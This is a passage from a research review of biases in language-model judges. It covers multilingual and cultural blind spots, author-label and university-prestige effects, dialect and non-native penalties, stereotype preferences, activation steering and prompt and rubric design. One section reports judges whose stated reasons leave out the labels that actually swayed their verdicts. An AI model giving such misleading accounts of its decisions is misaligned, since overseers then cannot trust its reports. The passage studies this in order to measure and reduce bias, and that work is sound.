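Including the language effect improved the prediction most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. Judges therefore seem to disfavour Yoruba answers more than perplexity explains. But the perplexity figures are noisy, partly because GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers to match each judge's style. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this noise could make perplexity look less important than it is.

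*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reached a different result with answers of equal quality. It gave judges an English answer and its Chinese translation, and excluding ties, every judge chose the Chinese version more often. Yet the judges were more accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, scored 78.8% in English and 72.8% in Chinese. A judge can therefore be better at English without favouring it. The preference that Zhou and colleagues found may partly reflect poor comprehension, because a judge that can check the English answer but not the Yoruba one may choose the English one for that reason.

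### Cultural errors that judges miss

For *JuICE*, three models wrote 1,050 stories, sets of ideas and pieces of advice for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers and had two of them read each answer, highlight passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explain why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. The native speakers then checked the passages that others had marked, and the researchers kept the 7,470 errors on which all the human checkers agreed.

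Ten models then searched the answers for these errors. A flag counted as correct if the passage overlapped enough with a marked one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 55% of the errors, with 46% of its flags correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.51. This result may overstate its ability, because an earlier Gemini model had helped to find the errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

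Judges were better at finding errors that someone could look up than at noticing omissions. The six best judges caught 38% to 69% of false facts about a culture but only 19% to 31% of answers missing essential context. For example, one answer listed Indonesia's minority religions but left out Catholicism and Confucianism, which the government officially recognises.

Checking answers against documented facts didn't solve the problem. A method that verified claims one at a time reached an F1 of only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Another method, which compared answers with known customs, accepted a claim that modern Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles, because Korean garlic bread is often sweet. The Korean annotators found the combination unnatural.

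When the instructions included definitions and examples of each kind of error, Gemma 4 found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. Instructions can help a judge apply information it already has about Indonesian funerals, for example, but they can't make up for information it lacks.

The human annotations also have limits. Most of the annotators were young and had links to universities, and 13 of the 14 from Bangladesh were men. A second annotator confirmed only 64% of the errors marked in the American answers, compared with 87% in the Bengali answers. The final list leaves out disputed passages, so a judge gets no credit for flagging something that bothers only some local readers. *JuICE* also measures whether judges find errors, not what scores they give. A judge that misses an error will probably score the answer too high, but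 the size of the effect depends on the rubric.

### American and Chinese ratings of the same images

Lee and colleagues tested for a preference between American and Chinese norms. They generated 626 images of food, people and buildings, half with American features and half with Chinese ones. Each image came with a question, such as how good the food looks, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five raters from the United States and five from mainland China scored every image.

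Raters within each group agreed well (0.86 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the two groups' average scores had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture an image showed, so they disagreed about how good or appropriate something was.

Three models from American companies and three from Chinese companies then scored the images. The table shows the average distance between their scores and each group's ratings.

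| Images | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Leniency could explain this apparent preference for Chinese norms, which even the American models showed. The judges rarely gave a 1 or 2. On average, each group of human raters was more generous than the other to images from its own country. The judges' scores were closer to those of the more generous group in both cases, as leniency alone would produce. Lee and colleagues accept that which culture the judges appear to favor depends on the images chosen for the study, but argue that a cultural preference remains after correcting for leniency.

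The evidence comes from two attempts to change the judges' scores. On a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' average) to +1 (the US raters' average), the judges averaged −0.35 on Chinese images. Instructing them to answer as a typical American moved the average to −0.20, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed zero. Showing them five images with human ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5, moved the average the wrong way, toward the Chinese raters, to between −0.40 and −0.44. The result was nearly the same whether those ratings came from American or Chinese raters.

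However, neither method removed the leniency. When the US raters gave an image a 2 or lower, the judges did the same only 22% to 27% of the time, even with the most effective American persona, and the examples led to more 5s rather than more low scores. The remaining lean could therefore still be at least partly leniency, but the experiment shows that these personas and examples failed to make the judges score like the US group.

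The size and direction of the judges' cultural lean may not carry over to text. The judges scored generated pictures, and the raters were ten people aged 24 to 30 who knew both cultures. The effect of leniency does carry over, because it depends only on the scores. If American readers give an essay a 2 and Chinese readers give it a 4, a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 will seem to share the Chinese readers' taste. An advantage of text over pictures is that a request can name its audience, but a separate test with text is needed to show whether a judge then uses that audience's norms.

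### Is there one right score?

Some outputs have a correct score. If a rubric asks for accuracy, a list of Indonesia's officially recognised religions that omits Catholicism is wrong, even if most raters don't notice. Raters who know the facts should count for more in such cases, because a simple average would hide the error.

The images in *Jury Duty* are harder to reconcile with a single right score. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement between the groups, because careless raters would have disagreed within their groups too. If the question is how appealing a meal looks, the answer depends on who will eat it, so neither group has to be wrong. One group could still be mistaken, for instance if it holds a false belief about how fresh convenience-store food is.

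A better claim is that an output may have one right score for a given audience and purpose. A family in Chengdu and a family in Chicago could have good reasons to score the same itinerary differently. Even then, people within one audience may reasonably disagree, so a range of scores can represent their views better than a single number. It is unclear how often differences between audiences matter in practice. The two groups in *Jury Duty* both gave high scores or both gave low scores to 266 of the 626 images, but Lee and colleagues had looked for images the groups would disagree on.

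*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that allowing for several correct ratings can change which judge a researcher selects. Suppose US raters give an answer a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, for a combined average of 3. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the average but is one point away from both groups. For a Chinese audience, a judge that gives it a 4 would be the better choice, even though it is further from the average.

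### One human standard or several

The main argument for a pooled standard is that many decisions need one number. An app store has to rank its apps, and if its users come from several countries, an average weighted by the number of users in each country is a reasonable compromise. Pooling also gives more ratings per output, which reduces random error, and it avoids sorting people into national groups that may hide larger differences of age, region or class.

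But the pooled standard depends on who is in the pool. With five US and five Chinese raters, the average in the example is 3. With eight US and two Chinese raters it is 2.4, even though each group's ratings are the same. Pooling can also make a one-sided judge look good. In *Jury Duty*, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.27 with the group it matched better, while the kappa between the two human groups was below zero. If a judge only has to do as well as another human rater, that judge would pass by siding with one group.

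Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. This shows which groups the judge agrees with most and lets users find the results that matter to them. It requires more raters, because each group needs enough for a stable estimate, and a developer could still pick the groups that make its judge look best. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the groups before they see any scores, based on who will use the system.

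Researchers can report both each group's results and a weighted average, as long as they state the weights. For factual errors, one standard is enough if the raters know the culture.

Either method requires human ratings in the languages the judge will be used for, and these are often missing. Of the 33 multilingual papers in the survey, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human judgments only in English.

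## Social bias: the writer's identity and group stereotypes

A judge can also treat social groups differently within one country and language. The prompt may identify the writer as, for example, a woman or a professor at a famous university. The text itself may reveal the writer's background through dialect, non-native phrasing, names or pronouns. Its content may also fit a stereotype, whoever wrote it, as in a story with a female nurse and a male engineer. An evaluator can delete an author label, but removing a dialect means rewriting the text, and hiding the author does not change a preference for stereotyped stories.

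### Labels that describe the author

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested how labels affect six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." Each judge, run at temperature zero, picked the better text and gave a short reason. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

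They measured how much more often a judge chose the first text under one label than under the other. For example, if a judge chose the first story in 70 of 100 pairs when the label was "educated" and in 40 when the label was "uneducated", the shift is 30 points. The table gives the shifts on the stories for four of the judges. A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
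|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | 16 | 9 | 71 | 14 |
| Human or language model | 16 | 7 | 25 | 11 |
| Educated or uneducated | 8 | 19 | 65 | 46 |
| Older or younger author | 8 | 7 | 29 | 15 |
| Male or female | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Black or white | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The largest shift in the study was 74 points, for Qwen3-235B and the education label. Some labels could be reasonable evidence for a factual answer, since an expert is more likely to be right about something the judge can't check. Using labels as evidence is harder to justify for a story, because the judge has the whole story to assess. Yet the average shift was larger for stories (about 23 points) than for factual answers (18).

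Gender had no consistent effect across the six judges and two collections, with shifts ranging from about −6 to +4 points. This is good evidence against a large general preference for men or women, but the measure could miss smaller effects or effects that vary between pairs. If a judge switched to the man's text in ten pairs and to the woman's in ten others, the shift would be zero. Random switches could also hide a small effect, since ten of them in 100 pairs would typically produce a shift of about 3 points in either direction. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) had earlier tested identity labels such as "Female" and "Black" by counting any changed verdict as bias. That method detects changes that would otherwise cancel out, but it also counts random ones.

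### Why the judge's explanation is weak evidence

Marioriyad and colleagues also counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the labels. On the stories, none of the four judges in the table mentioned any kind of label in more than 5.5% of its explanations. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never mentioned the date, although the date moved its choices by 71 points.

Explanations can also mention a label that has little effect on the model's choices. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. It mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations on the factual answers but in only 13% on the stories, where the education label shifted its choices by a large amount.

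One reason for the mismatch is that the prompt, like LaQual's, asked for the verdict before the reason. Most texts also have several strengths and weaknesses, so a judge can truthfully praise the vivid language of whichever story it picks. An auditor who reads one explanation will find it plausible, because the bias shows up only when the same texts get a different verdict under different labels. A mention of the author's education in an explanation is a useful warning, but its absence is weak evidence that the label had no effect.

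### University names in peer review

Author bias can affect scientific peer review because some journals and conferences show reviewers the authors' names. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. The researchers paired each paper with invented authors from eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, then compared the same paper's ratings across those authors.

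All nine models favoured authors from highly ranked universities, but their stated ratings were usually the same for both authors. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the author from the stronger university a higher rating in 25.2% of comparisons and a lower one in 7.4%; the rest were ties. Authors with 100 publications at top venues also did better than authors with none, and senior researchers did better than undergraduates. Gender effects were smaller and differed between models.

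For the seven open models, the researchers also calculated the average rating from the token probabilities. This made the preference much more visible. The table shows the results for Ministral 8B on accepted papers.

| Rating | Stronger university higher | Weaker university higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated whole number | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Average from probabilities | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

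Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that later training may have hidden the preference in the stated ratings without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation. Suppose a model chooses between a 6 and a 7, and gives the 7 a probability of 0.70 with one university and 0.72 with another. It states a 7 both times, but the averages are 6.70 and 6.72, which counts as a win for the second university. Without ties, the stronger university wins 74% of the comparisons of stated ratings and 72% of those based on probabilities. So the probabilities reveal the preference in many more cases, but they don't show that it is more one-sided. The win rates also don't measure the size of the difference, which may often be tiny.

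Small differences can still change decisions. The model QwQ-32B recommended accepting 21.4% of the rejected papers when the author came from a stronger university and 17.5% when the author came from a weaker one. It recommended rejecting 3.2% of the accepted papers when the author came from a stronger university and 7.9% when the author came from a weaker one.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found a smaller effect in 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten published papers. The model scored the quality of papers by authors at less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower when acting as an editor and 0.6% lower when acting as a reviewer. Gender and race alone changed the outcomes by 0.3% or less. However, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and the gender gap in recommended rejections differed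 by 1.6 percentage points.

Hiding the author may not be enough. In the same study, after the researchers had removed the names from the ten papers, GPT-4o mini still identified who had really written six of them, probably because it had seen earlier versions or news coverage in training. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts as well.

They also had another small OpenAI model write 8,000 academic CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, a much wider gap than in US national data (53.7% and 40.8%). Yet gender had little overall effect on the reviews. As with political opinions, a stereotype in what a model writes is weak evidence of how a model scores, and here different models did the writing and the judging.

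### Non-native English and dialect

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested non-native English directly. They wrote 60 answers in standard academic English, 20 each for maths, programming and essays. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8". Two open models graded every version from 1 to 10 and were explicitly told to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. The table shows the average number of points the essays lost.

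| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming the penalties were mostly close to zero, which Jadhav and colleagues attribute to the clear right answers in these subjects. That is plausible, but both models gave nearly all the maths answers close to full marks, which left little room for a difference to show.

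The penalty counts as bias because the instructions excluded style, which can otherwise be a legitimate part of an essay grade. The main doubt is whether the versions had equal content, since the researchers wrote every version and turning an argument into slang can make it less precise. There were also only 20 essays. The results are still strong evidence that these two judges can penalise non-native writers for their phrasing, though the size of the penalty may differ for real students' essays.

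Studies of real essays can use larger samples, but their comparisons are weaker. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined a model's scores for 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Within each proficiency band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian. The bands are broad, so the European-language group may have written somewhat better essays. The study can't separate such a difference in quality from bias without more precise human scores.

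*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native writers when the model correctly identified them as non-native, though the effect changed direction between sets of essays. The inferred identity could be affecting the scores, but the writers who are easiest to identify may also make the most language mistakes.

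The evidence on dialect comes mainly from African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. A program translated the requests and answers into the dialect using fixed rules. After translation, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and all 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals.

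Awkward translation could explain this. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of the translation methods only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, and 11 of the 17 models gave the dialect version the higher average score. In those pairs the standard English version was generally the translation, so a penalty for awkward text would have helped the dialect. The models also had to score these texts without a request, which reward models don't normally do. The results are better evidence that the models lose accuracy on translated dialect text than that they penalize the dialect in general.

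*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions in standard English with the same meaning. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and articulation, and on average rated the standard versions more favourably. Most differences were small to moderate when the models rated the tweets separately, but they generally grew when both versions appeared in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger.

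These ratings describe traits rather than quality, but "articulate" and "incoherent" are close to criteria in many rubrics. The result also complicates the case for pairwise comparison, which cancels out a judge's general severity but may draw more attention to a difference in dialect. Even when both versions of a tweet got the same score, the probabilities behind the scores could differ, as they did for university names.

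### Content that fits a stereotype

A judge given no information about the writer can still give higher scores to texts that repeat a stereotype. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of continuations that both made sense in context, one fitting a stereotype and one going against it. On average across all groups, four of the models looked close to neutral or leaned only slightly towards the stereotype.

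The average hid preferences that ran in opposite directions for different groups, so a test needs to report each group separately. All five models favoured stereotypes about gender, and four favoured stereotypes about occupations. For religion, all five favoured the continuation that went against the stereotype, and four did so for race. In a wider comparison of 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured the stereotype for gender and occupation, and none favoured the opposite. For race, seven models leaned towards the stereotype and seven leaned against it.

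The group can also appear in the request. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed the race or gender of a person in the prompt and left the answer the same. A reward model gave the answer a higher score when the person was white or male. The answer's wording can't explain the difference in scores, although the same advice might occasionally suit one person better than another.

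Many safety tests also use model judges to decide how harmful a stereotype is. *StereoTales* (2026) compared models' harm ratings with those of 247 people in the UK. The ratings broadly agreed, but the models rated stereotypes about social class, age and political belief as less harmful than the people did. Models from American, European and Chinese companies all showed this gap, so a panel of judges from different companies would probably share it. However, the UK raters are only one possible standard.

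### Changing a judge's internal activations

If explanations are unreliable, researchers can look for bias inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared the activations for answers with and without misleading cues.

In one study, seven language models scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 10. Seven kinds of cue were added to the answers, including fake citations, claims about what other reviewers thought, and the author's social identity. Negative cues lowered the average scores from all seven models, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. For Llama 3.1 8B, a negative identity label lowered scores by 0.94 points on average and by about 2 points on two benchmarks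 about social situations. But the paper's example of such a label is "provided by an extremist". There may be some reason to distrust an answer from an extremist, so this result doesn't show a penalty for race or gender.

The researchers then examined activations in three open models. Each kind of cue moved the activations in its own characteristic directions, more distinctly in the later layers. To test whether such a direction could affect the score, they changed the activations at one layer:

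new activations = old activations + α × bias direction

A positive α lowered the scores of answers without a cue, much as adding the cue would have. A negative α returned answers with a cue to nearly their original scores. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction changed the scores less than a tenth as much. Using the direction for a different kind of cue had an intermediate effect, so the directions overlap but aren't interchangeable.

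This experiment gives stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on the scores. It shows that these directions can produce and undo biased scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also use other mechanisms when it scores normally. They tested the changes on only three kinds of negative cue and found the directions using cases in which the score had moved by at least 2 points, so weaker biases may work differently.

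The activations also helped to predict which cues would lower a score. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, a simple predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that only read the text. AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen lowered score above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing. Detecting the cue itself was much easier (an AUC of about 0.97), because the activations often changed even when the score didn't. A change in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the score is biased. The method also requires access to the activations, which companies don't usually give to customers.

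### When typos make a judge report bias

Judges also measure social bias in other models' output, where their error can be in the opposite direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 3,822 replies to questions designed to elicit stereotypes. In one question, two employees work a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The model has to say who lacked stamina, but the question doesn't identify the person. A reply counts as biased if it picks one of the two names and neutral if it picks neither.

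The replies came from 42 questions, each with 91 pairs of names, and covered age, gender, religion, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation and social class. Four judges decided which person, if any, each reply supported. The researchers then altered the replies in one of five ways: typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, a combination of these three, or informal spelling with expressions from other varieties of English. They tested each type at five strengths. The table shows how many verdicts changed at a strength of 30%, which the researchers consider closest to real user text.

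| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased | Combined: biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

Typos changed about 11% of Llama's "neutral" verdicts but only 0.1% of its "biased" ones. The share of replies it labelled biased rose from about 45% to 51%, although the typos added no new claims. For GPT-5.4, changes in the two directions nearly balanced, and the difference was not statistically significant. Typos may therefore have little effect on a study that uses a strong judge, but they could lead a study that uses a small, cheap judge to report bias that isn't there.

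Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole reply to conclude that it supports neither person, but can pick a name from a single readable fragment. Alternatively, the judge may match a misspelled name to the closest option without considering any stereotype. The study can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also didn't check whether the judge picked the name the stereotype would suggest, or have people confirm that the noisy replies kept their meaning. The results show that noise makes weak judges more likely to report that a reply takes a side, which this test counts as bias.

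Across the four judges under combined noise, the false reports were most common for religion (102 cases) and disability (101) and least common for gender (39). Adding expressions such as "lah" from Singapore English or "yaar" from Indian English changed about as many verdicts as adding internet slang. The researchers left out dialect grammar, partly because treating it as noise would repeat the prejudice that earlier studies had documented. Their results therefore can't show whether judges also report too much bias in text by people who speak these varieties.

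## Constrained prompts and standardised metrics

The LaQual paper's first two remedies for bias are carefully worded prompts and standardised metrics. They do different jobs, though people often treat them as one remedy. A constrained prompt limits what the judge considers and how it replies, for example with an instruction to ignore the author and return a whole number. A standardised metric fixes the criteria and the scale, so that the judge applies the same test to every output. An evaluator can use either without the other, for example by telling the judge to ignore the author but changing the criteria for each essay, or by giving it a fixed five-point scale for "quality" with no further instructions.

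### A vague and a constrained prompt for the same essay

Suppose a judge has to score a student's essay in favour of a higher minimum wage. A vague prompt might read:

> Rate this essay from 1 to 10. Consider whether it is convincing, balanced and appropriate.

A constrained prompt with a standardised metric might read:

> Score only how well the essay supports its own conclusion. Ignore whether the conclusion is right, who wrote the essay, and its grammar and style. Quote the passage that most affects your score, then give one whole number.
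>
> 1: The essay gives no reasons.
> 2: It gives reasons but no evidence.
> 3: It gives relevant evidence for at least one main reason.
> 4: It gives relevant evidence for every main reason.
> 5: It also answers the strongest objection.

| Possible error | What the constrained prompt changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewards a conclusion it favours. | The conclusion no longer counts. | The judge may accept evidence for that conclusion more easily. |
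| The judge marks down non-native phrasing. | Grammar and style no longer count. | The judge may not follow the instruction. |
| A 6 means something different for each essay. | Every level has a description. | "Relevant" and "strongest" have no definition. |
| The judge gives a score without checking the text. | The judge has to quote a passage. | The judge may choose an unrepresentative passage. |

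The constrained prompt works by leaving fewer decisions to the judge. With the vague prompt, the judge has to work out what "convincing" means and how much it counts, which leaves room for its own preferences. Suppose it gives evidence a weight of 0.8 and its agreement with the conclusion a weight of 0.2. Two essays on opposite sides both deserve a 4 for evidence, but they get a 5 and a 2 for agreement:

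0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6

If agreement no longer counts and the judge assesses the evidence fairly, both essays get a 4. If the judge gives the evidence on the side it disfavours a 3.5, a gap of 0.5 remains, which is nearly as large as the original 0.6 and now looks like a difference in evidence.

Words like "balanced" are hard to constrain because they have several reasonable meanings. A balanced essay on climate policy could give both sides equal space, or give each side space in proportion to its evidence. A rubric can define the word, but then the rubric's author has chosen the standard. If a rubric requires essays to state their thesis in the first paragraph, writers who learned to build up to their conclusion will always lose a point, whichever judge applies it. PoliticsBench had a similar problem because it counted nuance as a left-wing trait in every response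 it scored.

### Do detailed rubrics help?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, compared a detailed rubric with a bare request to score an answer from 1 to 10. They took 50 good answers and made 11 altered versions of each, for example with extra words, an irrelevant citation or a factual error. The detailed rubric lowered scores overall, but the alterations reduced scores by about as much with either prompt. They conclude that the sensitivity to alterations comes from the judge, not the prompt.

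Some of that sensitivity is desirable, because several of the alterations made the answers worse. A wrong or irrelevant citation lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94, while extra length lowered it only to 8.78. Still, the study provides no evidence that a more detailed rubric makes a judge ignore irrelevant features.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) on pairs of MT-Bench answers. The best method combined the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judged each pair in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. Reasoning without the rubric raised it by 7.3 points. Five combinations of judge and method brought statistically significant improvements, but none used the rubric alone. One possible reason is that the judge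 scored each criterion from 1 to 5 but then picked the winner separately, so it could still decide how much each criterion counted.

### When the scoring prompt changes the score

The layout of a rubric can introduce errors, as Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. While scoring a financial assistant, they noticed that adding an example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then tested five judges at temperature zero and changed only the scoring prompt. Their standard prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5 and included no reference answer. The table shows the share of scores that changed on a benchmark of 2,780 answers.

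| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 24.2% | 46.2% |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 30.9% | 34.9% |
| Letters (A to E) instead of numbers | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 39.0% | 36.5% |

A prompt change can alter scores without making them agree less with human scores. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores, usually by one point, but their correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Including a reference answer with full marks changed the most scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and it also brought their scores closer to the human ones. Reference answers with lower scores were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give other answers a score similar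 to the reference answer's.

The study calls all these effects "scoring bias", but they aren't necessarily biases against any group. For example, reversing the list would disadvantage conservative essays only if it lowered their scores more than those of other essays, which the study didn't test. A reference answer could introduce political bias more directly. If it argues for higher taxes, the judge may treat its arguments as the standard for a 5.

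*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports related effects for six judges on four datasets.

The judges favoured particular positions in the list of levels, and the order of the criteria also affected their scores. The 2026 paper proposes scoring each text several times with the levels in different orders, so that every score appears equally often in every position. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes another method, which is to ask a model for random numbers, estimate which ones it favours and correct its score probabilities. Both methods address the layout of the scale but do not change the content of the criteria.

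### Which scale agrees best with people?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

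This doesn't show that five or six levels are better than ten. Raters could use fractions such as 3.7 on every scale, whereas LaQual allows only whole numbers from 1 to 5. The human scores also changed with the scale, and people agreed least with each other on the 0-to-10 scale. Some of the lower agreement on that scale may therefore come from the people.

The best scale also depended on the task. For MT-Bench answers, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 on the 0–5 scale), but each task had only 25 items, so such differences are uncertain. Open-ended tasks were harder on every scale. On the 0–5 scale, for example, agreement was 0.582 for rating summaries, compared with 0.905 for rating how similar two sentences are.

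The choice of scale can also affect which raters a judge appears to match. On the 0 to 10 scale, the judges agreed more with the six women (0.805) than with the six men (0.751), but on the 0 to 5 scale the figures were almost equal (0.831 and 0.839). The men agreed less with each other on the 0 to 10 scale, so noisier ratings could explain the gap without any gender bias in the judges.

### Telling the judge to be fair

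LaQual's scoring prompt asks the judge to be "objective and fair". *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more specific warnings work better. The standard prompt in that study already told judges to avoid bias and be as objective as possible. In one test, judges chose between a correct answer in plain language and a wrong one with invented citations, such as a 2021 paper supposedly showing that phones die if charged past 100%. The researchers then added a warning that described "authority bias" and explained that citations don't make an answer correct. In a separate test, the judge reviewed its first verdict for authority bias and then decided again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

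| Judge | General instruction | Specific warning | Review of first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The specific warning prevented many errors that the general instruction did not. The review was less effective because judges often identified a citation as false but still found no bias in their verdict, on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question. Specific warnings didn't help with every bias. A warning about attractive formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges, which was above 90% without it.

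In the authority test, the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that simply distrusted citations would do better on the test but might reject correct answers with real sources. Testing the same warning on correct answers with citations would show whether it made the judge fairer or only gave it the opposite bias. The questions also had right answers, so the results may not apply to essays.

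Instructions about identity have worked less reliably. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested simple anti-bias prompts on models that choose job candidates to interview. The prompts failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between racial and gender groups by up to 12%. Earlier work had suggested that such prompts could remove these gaps in controlled tests.

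*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested whether hiring decisions changed when the prompt included a statement encouraging diversity or a request for reasons. Neither consistently reduced the gender differences, and the request for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate. An instruction can therefore change how strict a model is without making it fairer. Hiring decisions differ from quality scores, but instructions also failed to remove bias from the essay graders that Jadhav and colleagues tested, which penalised non-native phrasing even when told to ignore it.

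### Hiding irrelevant information

Deleting an author's name from the prompt is a stronger constraint than telling the model to ignore it, because a name left in the prompt can still affect the score. The same applies to other irrelevant material. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had model judges compare two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt without changing the code. Adding a distraction reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on one task from 77.46% to 62.51%.

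Soumik gave model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. An evaluator could often hide formatting easily by converting every answer to plain text before scoring, unless layout is part of the task, as it is when a user asks for a table.

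Hiding information works less well when the text reveals it in other ways. In the study by Howell and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o mini identified who wrote several anonymised papers. The hidden information may also be relevant. If an essay on immigration argues from the writer's own experience as an immigrant, deleting every sign of that background would remove much of its evidence. Masking country names can likewise remove facts that a judge needs to assess a conflict. An evaluator can score a sample with and without the information to see how much it changes the scores, then decide whether it should affect them.

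Karvonen and Marks tried to remove identity inside the model instead, by finding directions in its activations that corresponded to race and gender and neutralising them while it ran. This reduced bias in all the hiring scenarios they tested, including realistic ones where anti-bias prompts failed. The method can work even when the text reveals a candidate's identity, but only for judges whose activations are accessible, such as LaQual's open model Qwen-32B.

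### Training a judge against bias

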